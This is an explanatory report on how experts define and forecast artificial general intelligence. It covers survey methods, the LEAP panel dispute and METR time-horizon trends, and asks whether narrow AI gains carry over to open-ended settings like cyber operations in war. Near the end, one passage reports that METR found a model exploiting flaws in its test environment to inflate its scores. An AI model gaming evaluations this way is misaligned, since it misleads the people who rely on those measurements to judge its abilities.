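# When experts expect artificial general intelligence, and whether narrow AI gains carry over to open-ended settings such as war

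## What AGI, narrow AI and an open-ended environment mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. Some researchers expect it within a few years, some expect it decades from now, and some doubt it will ever come. They disagree partly because they use the term for different events. They also disagree about transfer, a system's ability to keep a skill when the task or setting differs from the one in which it learned. AI has made its clearest gains on tasks with fixed rules and quick scoring. Whether those gains carry over to open-ended environments is a separate question. In these environments, of which war is an extreme example, goals are vague, conditions shift and someone is trying to defeat the system.

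Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that could replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of operations". Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition put more emphasis on novelty, describing systems that could learn to solve problems "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". Most definitions that forecasters use today are closer to Gubrud's. They are based on whether machines can do the work that people now do, so the ability to handle unfamiliar situations has to be inferred from that.

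### Three definitions behind the forecasts

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines two milestones that the surveys ask about. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better than human workers and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when the same is true of every occupation. Both questions exclude work in which being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

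A third definition, which does use the term AGI, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The paper covers a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people who have proven accurate in forecasting tournaments).

| | HLMI | FAOL | The Institute's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What machines must do | Every task | Every occupation | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
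| Whom they must beat | Human workers | Human workers | A professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards |
| Cost | Below the human cost | Below the human cost | At most five times the human cost |
| Physical work | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| What must exist | The ability to build such machines | The ability to build such machines | A system on the market |

Each definition is stricter than the other in some respects. HLMI cannot arrive until a machine could install the wiring in a new house better and more cheaply than an electrician, a task that is one of the 39 Grace and colleagues asked about separately. AGI in the Institute's sense could arrive even if no machine could do that job. But the Institute's definition requires a commercial product that outperforms a professional in the top tenth, while the AI Impacts wording doesn't specify which human worker the machine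 has to beat.

The Institute's panellists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, so each answer includes a guess about other people's judgement. A footnote in the same publication defines the system differently, as AI that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition sets a higher human standard but is less precise about the share of tasks.

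The wording of a question can greatly change the forecast. Respondents in 2023 put an even chance of FAOL about 70 years later than an even chance of HLMI, although the two seem to be nearly the same event, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Perhaps people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or perhaps they answered about adoption despite being instructed not to. The questions also differed in that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the FAOL question followed a series of questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Whatever the cause, a gap this large is a good reason to distrust any single date.

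### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even with a fixed definition, the arrival of AGI can mean three different moments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, separates them. The first is capability, when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. The second is deployment, when that ability reaches widely used products or workflows. The third is social transformation, when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

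A predicted date for one stage therefore can't be used as the date for another. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability and economists mostly forecast transformation, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. That shows a long lag is possible, but it is weak evidence of how long the lag will be for AI, because software spreads faster than wiring (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough AI might help with its own rollout.

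Even Sarma and colleagues blur the distinction between the stages. They describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although survey respondents were told to ignore deployment. Elsewhere they use an older survey's looser definition of HLMI, the ability to do most professions as well as a typical human.

For military questions, capability is often the stage to watch, because a dangerous ability can matter long before it is widely used, perhaps as soon as one state has one working system. Labour and education policy can wait for measurable effects, as Sarma and colleagues point out, but security policy has less room to wait. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) called definitions based on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate much of research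 and development, work alone for long periods, or change military outcomes.

### Narrow AI, and why language models do not fit the old division

A narrow AI system is built or trained for one kind of task, such as playing Go or recognising vehicles. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers a practical test, which is whether people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure the system to restore its performance after a small change in context or goal. Until very recently, every AI system in practical use was clearly narrow by that standard.

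Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not narrow AI. The same model can draft a contract, debug a program and translate a poem if the user simply changes the instruction. But a model that can do many tasks does not necessarily do them equally well. Burnell and colleagues call this uneven ability "jagged" and propose to map it by testing systems on ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition, and comparing the results with those of a broad sample of educated adults. They expect a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty to struggle in at least some real situations. In an earlier scoring of this type, cited by Sarma and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory a serious weakness.

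"Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, scores performance and breadth separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" because it is superb at one task. The language models of about 2024 count as "Emerging AGI" because they had not reached the level of the median skilled adult across most tasks. The levels above that median require reaching the 90th percentile of skilled adults, then the 99th, then outperforming everyone.

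According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that this still treats breadth as a yes-or-no property, and they proposed five degrees of it. Only a system at the fifth degree could do the full range of human cognitive tasks. The 2024 verdict is also now disputed. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it does.

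The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the stretch inside the cloud, although no one will be able to tell which step takes them into it. The concept of AGI is most useful while AGI is still far away, and Ord thinks it was already becoming unclear by 2026.

### What makes a setting open-ended

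Breadth is a property of the system. How well its skill holds up also depends on where people put it to work. An open-ended environment is one whose possible situations, actions and goals nobody can list in advance. Settings are open-ended to different degrees, and six features matter most:

- Goals are unclear. Nobody has agreed on a score, or several aims pull against each other.
- Information is hidden, so that the same evidence fits several states of the world.
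- Actions are unlisted. The best move may be one that nobody had thought of as a move.
- Feedback is rare or late, and there are few chances to learn from mistakes.
- Conditions change, so that yesterday's data describe a world that has gone.
- Opponents adapt, and look for whatever the system handles badly.

Go has almost none of these. Two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Both players see every stone, and the rules don't change. On each turn, a player can pass or choose from at most 361 points. The result comes only when the game ends, but it is certain, and a program can get more results by playing millions of games against itself. Go does have an adaptive opponent, and a good one will look for weaknesses, but only by placing stones on the same grid. The game is complex, with more possible positions than there are atoms in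 the observable universe, but it is still a closed environment.

An air strike can depend on a cyberattack. In June 2025 American forces hit three Iranian nuclear sites in less than half an hour. According to The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026), US Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm, disrupted a separate military system connected to the sites, which helped prevent Iran from launching missiles at the aircraft. The timing of such a cyberattack is critical, because the defenders may notice and recover before the aircraft arrive if it comes too early, and will already have launched their missiles if it comes too late.

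Planners in such a case want to switch something off so that the aircraft can get in and out safely. They have to weigh that against the risk that using an intrusion will show the victim the vulnerability it exploited. Much of the enemy's network is hidden from the attackers, and they have no fixed list of allowed moves. The American operators, for example, avoided the harder job of breaking into systems at the fortified sites and instead attacked a node on a connected network, a device that officials would not identify. Feedback comes only once, during the operation itself, and it is ambiguous because a missile may stay on its launcher for several reasons.

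The American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026 illustrates both changing conditions and adaptive opponents. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, describes years of Israeli work on compromised traffic cameras and phone networks, which revealed where officials would be and when. Once the bombing began, those routines broke down, targets could head for bunkers, and the feeds lost much of their value. About four hours in, the Iranian government cut off the country's internet, a change to the setting itself that no Go player can make. Uren doubts that hacking was the only reason, since the government also does this during unrest at home, but suspects that cyber campaigns face a general limit because the better they work, the more reason the victim has to disconnect.

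The window for cyber operations may not close completely. *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, relays a claim by General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, that cyber operations continued in layers through the first 57 hours of the conflict with Iran. Iran may also be an easy case, and Erica Lonergan, a cyber policy specialist, told The Record that she would not generalise from it to a conflict with an adversary like China.

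But some parts of such an operation are narrow tasks, such as picking out a radar in a satellite picture or finding a flaw in a known piece of software. People disagree about whether an AI that does these tasks well would also do well at the whole operation. The definitions of AGI also differ on how much of the operation an AI must be able to do. HLMI covers every task, from the staff work to the flying, while the Institute's AGI could plan the strike but might be unable to fly the aircraft.

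### How to read a forecast

A date for AGI is usually one point from a forecaster's probability distribution over many years. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. The forecaster also gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving between the 25% and 75% years, a 25% chance of arriving earlier, and a 25% chance of arriving later or never.

The median year of a forecast can differ from its most likely year, and it doesn't show how widely the forecast is spread. Ord's example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In early 2026, the most likely year in this forecast was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Such forecasts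 typically have a long tail of later dates, because AGI can be late by much more than it can be early.

Some forecasts hold only if AGI arrives at all. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The panel's dates assume that this happens: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To get the plain chance of AGI by 2050, multiply the two: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The "median of 2050" thus stands for a 40% chance, and the same sum gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The plain chance reaches one half somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (These are rough figures, since the expert in the middle on one question need not be in the middle on the other.)

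Surveys add a further complication because they combine hundreds of people's forecasts into one curve. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to them, and averaged the curves. Half of the respondents supplied years for fixed probabilities, and the other half supplied probabilities for fixed years. The first format gave an even chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second gave an even chance within 34. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the published curve gives them equal weight.

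Averaging also hides disagreement. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and combined the questions about tasks and occupations. A quarter of the experts gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The average of those two figures, about 30%, describes neither group. A wide curve can therefore mean that everybody is unsure or that confident experts disagree. Adamczewski recommends showing the spread of individual answers and quoting two points on the curve, here 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of the median alone. A bigger sample would measure the average opinion more precisely, but it would not narrow that range, because the experts would still be as uncertain and divided as before.

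## What surveys of experts say about when AGI will arrive

In most surveys, AI experts have given an even chance of human-level AI by a date between the early 2040s and the early 2060s. The date depends heavily on the question, and researchers asked about whole occupations instead of tasks give dates in the next century. The surveys are good evidence that many experts take AGI this century seriously and that they disagree about it, but much weaker evidence for any particular year.

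### From 2012 to 2023

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported on a short questionnaire they gave to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), loosely defined as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave HLMI roughly an even chance of arriving by the middle of the century. They expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, less than 30 years after that.

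AI Impacts began its own survey series in 2016 with the stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task. The 352 researchers who responded had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. The survey also asked about FAOL, the full automation of every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 years and 90% within 200. Such round numbers suggest that respondents meant "a very long time" and had not worked out a date.

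Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of the tasks that humans are paid to do machines could do instead. The median respondent thought that machines could already do 21.5% of these tasks, and expected 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents gave machines an even chance of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50, so they expected the step from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. This may help explain why questions about "every task" produce late dates, since the answer depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

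*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers from NeurIPS and ICML. They gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, which was not significantly different from the 2016 result. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2022 and 2023.

| Year of survey | Who answered | Event | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | HLMI, loosely defined | About 2050 |
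| 2016 | 352 researchers | HLMI | 2061 |
| 2016 | The same survey | FAOL | 2116 (median answer) |
| 2018 | People at three AI conferences | Machines able to do 90% of paid tasks | 2043 |
| 2018 | The same survey | Machines able to do 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| 2019 | 296 researchers | Human-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 researchers | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2022 | The same survey | FAOL | 2164 |
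| 2023 | 2,778 researchers | HLMI | 2047 |
| 2023 | The same survey | FAOL | 2116 |
| 2026 | A standing panel of experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| 2026 | Superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |

(The two appearances of 2116 are a coincidence. The 2016 figure is the answer of the middle respondent, and AI Impacts got the 2023 figure by averaging everybody's curves.)

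The survey dates don't really fit Sarma and colleagues' description of "a consistent shift toward earlier estimates". The first change, from about 2050 to 2061, was towards a later date, although it means little because both the definition and the respondents had changed. The date then barely moved for six years, from 2061 in the 2016 survey (45 years away) to 2060 in the 2022 survey (38 years away).

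In the next survey, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts notes that the fourteen months between the two surveys were eventful and included the release of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues also found that respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. Some of the shift may come from asking different people, since AI Impacts invited researchers from six publication venues in 2023, up from two. But most of it probably reflects changed views, because the questions were almost identical and respondents had just watched language models improve a great deal.

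### The survey of late 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. The subtitle of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises them as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. This is only one milestone, and a narrow one compared with HLMI, but respondents who thought such a proof was 30 years away probably had that in mind when dating everything that seemed harder. Even the dates from late 2024 therefore rest partly on an outdated assumption.

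### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly, unlike the AI Impacts surveys. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the organisers individually chose 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who answer new questions every month. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. When the panel's average forecast moves, the Institute can check whether individuals changed their minds.

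In the eighth wave of questions, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it comes, a median year of 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI eventually arrives. With an 80% chance that it does, their 50% forecast for 2050 becomes an overall chance of about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the panel's conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between its forecasts of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so a straight line between those two points gives 2057 or 2058.

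Combining medians in this way is only approximate, as three imaginary experts show:

| | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it comes | Plain chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Expert B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Expert C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Middle answer | 80% | 50% | 24% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own unconditional probabilities is 24%. With other numbers, multiplying the medians can give a result that is too low instead. Calculating the error for the real panel would require the individual answers, so this method can't give a date much more precise than "the later 2050s".

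The superforecasters' date of 2047 happens to match the one AI Impacts found for HLMI in 2023, but the forecasts differ. The panel's AGI does no physical work, whereas HLMI has to do all of it. The AI Impacts date is also the year by which respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving, without assuming that it ever would, although they did assume that science would continue undisturbed.

In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The median expert gave an even chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The experts' date is about 20 years before the conditional date for AGI, so most panellists evidently see a large gap between success at well-defined software tasks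 and success at every desk job. The superforecasters expected both events earlier than the experts did, so AI specialists don't always give the earliest dates.

The Institute also asked, in the summer of 2025 and again in this wave, how important AI will be by 2040. It used a ten-level scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is an example of level 8, agriculture is an example of level 9, and the rise of humans is level 10. On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. These changes are small compared with the 13-year jump that AI Impacts recorded in 2023, though the two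 questions measure different things.

### The dispute over a LEAP question

Another LEAP question, from the first wave in 2025, described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can outcompete any human software engineer, write novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and develop new cures for cancer. The average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

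A November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, criticised the question on two grounds. One was anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards figures or options they have just seen. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. No option described progress more or less stopping, so respondents who expected that had to pick "slow". Those who were unsure might have taken the three descriptions as a guide to the sensible range.

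One of the report's authors replied, in a personal capacity, that the question asked which scenario best matched reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author said that listing more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions covered the extremes. The author added that some panellists held the opposite view and thought the slow scenario had already happened.

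The reply shows that the categories were logically complete, but the wording could still have affected the answers. The critic was right that one version of a question can't settle whether it did. To measure anchoring, the Institute would have to give a random half of the panel a version with a stagnation scenario and compare the answers. The author said that LEAP includes tests of framing and that the Institute would publish more about them.

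The critic's other objection was about what the 23% measured. The Institute had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Suppose one forecaster is almost certain that 30% of panellists will choose "slow", and another thinks this share is only slightly more likely than not. Both should answer 30%, but neither has given a probability that progress will be slow.

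The critic compared this to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The answer will be close to 0% or 100%, because an eruption is hard to miss. A forecaster who thinks an eruption is 60% likely could reasonably reply "100%", the most likely share, or "60%", the average of the two outcomes weighted by their chances. Only the second reply reveals the forecaster's probability, and the question did not make clear which kind the Institute wanted.

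The author defended the method, saying that asking about other people's judgement lets the Institute reward accurate forecasters even when a question has no objective answer, and that published research supports the approach. The author also maintained that the results could be presented as probabilities if the "best matching" qualifier was included. But after further criticism, notably from a blogger called titotal, the Institute changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same correction in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

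The objection about vote shares doesn't apply to the 2026 question on AGI, which asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. The answer is a real probability because a majority will either form or not. But panellists still have to guess what other people will say. A panellist who expects AGI by 2040 but thinks colleagues will be slow to admit it should give a later year.

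Comparing the two results lends some support to the worry about anchoring. If the first-wave answer is read as a probability, it implies a 23% chance of something close to AGI by the end of 2030. The later answers imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average, which a few enthusiasts can raise, while the second comes from medians. The phrase "best matching" also covers worlds that fall well short of the rapid description. Still, quoting the 23% as the experts' probability of near-AGI by 2030 would be a mistake.

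### Surveys that do not ask for a date

Some prominent recent surveys that ask experts about AI contain nothing usable as an AGI timeline. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) published a survey that asked 350 foreign policy experts who would hold power over AI by 2035. Its main findings include no date for AGI. The finding closest to a timeline is a split over how AI will develop. Some 46% expected the ability to build the most advanced systems to stay with a few actors, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. CFR suggests that the first group expects progress to keep depending on huge amounts of computing power, while the second expects breakthroughs that make advanced AI cheap.

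For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the largest survey of AI researchers, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) chose not to ask when AGI would arrive. They analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024 about benefits, risks, responsibilities and whether AGI is inevitable. They argue that forecasting surveys treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hide the uncertainty that is normal in science. Other surveys ask about methods instead of dates, including one by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on whether scaling up present systems will be enough to reach AGI.

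Other surveys ask about timing in a way that yields no probability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 63% of AI researchers thought that AGI would arrive within 20 years. This figure is a share of researchers, and it is compatible with very different average probabilities. If the 63% thought AGI only slightly more likely than not in that period, and the other 37% thought it nearly impossible, the average probability would be around one third. If the 63% were certain and the rest thought it as likely as not, the average would be above 80%.

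### How much the wording matters

The 69-year gap between the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL in the 2023 survey is the clearest sign of a problem with these forecasts. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents were similar. The gap must come from the questions and their context in the survey.

The gap also runs in the wrong direction. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in any occupation. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, and perhaps earlier, because some tasks belong to no occupation. In the exchange about LEAP, the Institute's author said that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations amount to the same thing. They may differ in ordinary speech, where a job includes responsibility and relationships as well as duties. But AI Impacts told respondents to set aside work in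 which being human matters in itself, and any remaining difference hardly seems enough to explain a gap of 69 years.

Respondents' answers also depended on whether they were asked for years or probabilities. The two formats gave dates of roughly 2040 and 2057, and the published date of 2047 is a compromise between them. AI Impacts gave each person only one format to avoid confusion, so no respondent had to confront the inconsistency.

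The 17-year effect of the format is therefore larger than the whole change in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. Even so, the surveys are a better guide to changes in expert opinion than to what experts believe at any one time. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's leader Katja Grace, explains that the team found this sensitivity in the early rounds and has kept all the versions since, with nearly identical wording. If the wording pushes answers in the same direction every time, most of the error cancels in comparisons between years.

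The Institute's earlier work, which the critic of LEAP brought up, shows an even larger effect. In a 2023 survey on existential risk, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when answering in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when people answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. The Institute's author fairly objected that this is a special problem with measuring very small probabilities. Forecasts of AGI deal in probabilities such as 20% or 50%, and nothing suggests that they are nearly as sensitive to how the question is asked. But the example does show that people can give a number without having a settled belief about it.

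### From answers to a curve

Adamczewski points out that judgement enters twice, when AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and when it combines the curves.

For the first step, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and have a long tail of late dates. The choice of family matters little within the range of the answers but much more outside it. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and a 30% chance within 50 years. The year when the chance reaches 50% then has to be estimated from the curve. A Weibull distribution, another common family, fits both answers exactly and reaches 50% after about 82 years, while a lognormal distribution fits them just as well and reaches 50% after about 94 years.

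Late dates such as 2116 depend on this kind of extrapolation more than early ones do. The gamma distribution also cannot represent "never", because its curve always approaches 100%. A researcher who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that machines will never do every task can express this only by giving low numbers, which the fitting step converts into a very late date. LEAP handles this better because respondents first forecast whether AGI will arrive before 2100, and then forecast when.

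The second step is to combine the curves, and the main decision is which answers to include. The much-quoted date of 2047 uses only the answers about tasks (HLMI). Adamczewski treated HLMI and the question about occupations (FAOL) as two attempts to ask about the same thing, pooled the answers, and found an even chance by 2073, 26 years later. This is a defensible reading of the data, but whether it is a better one depends on what the people who answered about occupations had in mind. If they were picturing a different event, such as society becoming willing to hand over whole jobs, pooling adds an error instead of removing one.

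Experts can also combine their forecasts themselves through the Delphi method, in which they answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Sarma and colleagues mention a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI from 2014 to 2024. Unlike a single questionnaire, the method gives people a chance to correct misunderstandings of the question. However, it is slow, and experts tend to drop out.

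### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. If those who expect AGI soon were more likely to respond, the survey's dates will be earlier than the full group would have given.

Grace replies that the rate is normal for a survey of this size. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but its estimate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. AI Impacts wrote individually to every author it could reach at the six venues, about 20,000 people. It paid respondents and described the topic vaguely as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay respondents and report a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Grace puts their rate at 4%, which counts only the responses they analysed.

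Much of Grace's defence concerns the survey's findings on the risk of human extinction, because critics most often suspect bias there. The best check excludes respondents who have thought more than a little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and the median risk stays at 5%. This is convincing for the risk estimate, but it doesn't show that the dates for HLMI would also stay the same.

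The most direct evidence on dates, by contrast, is that people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier. A sample with a representative share of this group would therefore give a slightly earlier date.

Whom researchers invite to a survey may affect its results more than who replies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that forecasts differed significantly between the conferences where they recruited people. Those at a meeting devoted to human-level AI expected it sooner and were more certain about it than those at the two general conferences. People who believe human-level AI is close are more likely to attend a conference about it, and attending may strengthen that belief.

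Experts' views also seem to vary with their employer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Compared with researchers at the leading AI companies, those at universities were more sceptical that AI will speed up its own development explosively. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the size of this gap. Company researchers see unreleased systems but also have a financial interest in optimism, so they could be better informed or biased, and a survey can't show which. Surveys that recruit researchers through their published papers probably give more weight to universities, because companies keep some of their work secret.

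O'Donovan and colleagues' deeper objection is that knowing how to build AI systems does not mean knowing when they will reach some threshold, and better sampling would not fix this. Research on other technologies suggests that the people closest to a technology are often the least certain about it. Grace grants much of this. The FAQ says that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. But governments that decide how fast to regulate AI already rely on some view of the future, and Grace would rather they start from the stated guesses of thousands of researchers than from the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

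## The view that AGI is a few years away

Researchers who expect AGI within a few years argue more from measured trends than from surveys. The length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete has grown exponentially, and these systems have begun to speed up AI research. If both trends continue, AI will take over AI research first and most other desk work soon afterwards. On this view, the many weaknesses of today's systems hardly matter as long as AI becomes good enough at improving AI.

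### The time-horizon trend

The trend that forecasters cite most comes from METR, a nonprofit that rates an AI by how long the same work takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success, P, on a task of length t:

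P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The gap is wider when the curve is flatter.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance of success on each two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

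The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. By May 2026 the tasks were too short for the newest models, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. It added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

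A working year is about 50 working weeks, so the horizon would have to double about 5.6 times to grow from a week to a year. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 20 months, until around the middle of 2028.

This extrapolation is fairly robust to errors in the human completion times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for such errors and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. A factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, so an error of that size in the starting point shifts the date by only about four months.

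A more serious worry is that each doubling of the time horizon may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth therefore took relatively little improvement in AI. But the horizon passed 30 minutes some time ago and has kept doubling, so the finding casts more doubt on the older part of the trend than on the recent part.

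Cheating may be a bigger problem for individual scores. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Its horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* argues that AGI will arrive in the late 2020s unless AI can max out METR's tasks and similar benchmarks without becoming AGI, or the fast doubling in time horizons is temporary and slows a lot in 2026 or 2027. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026. Most of the remaining dispute is about whether the benchmarks measure the right thing.

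### AI that speeds up AI research

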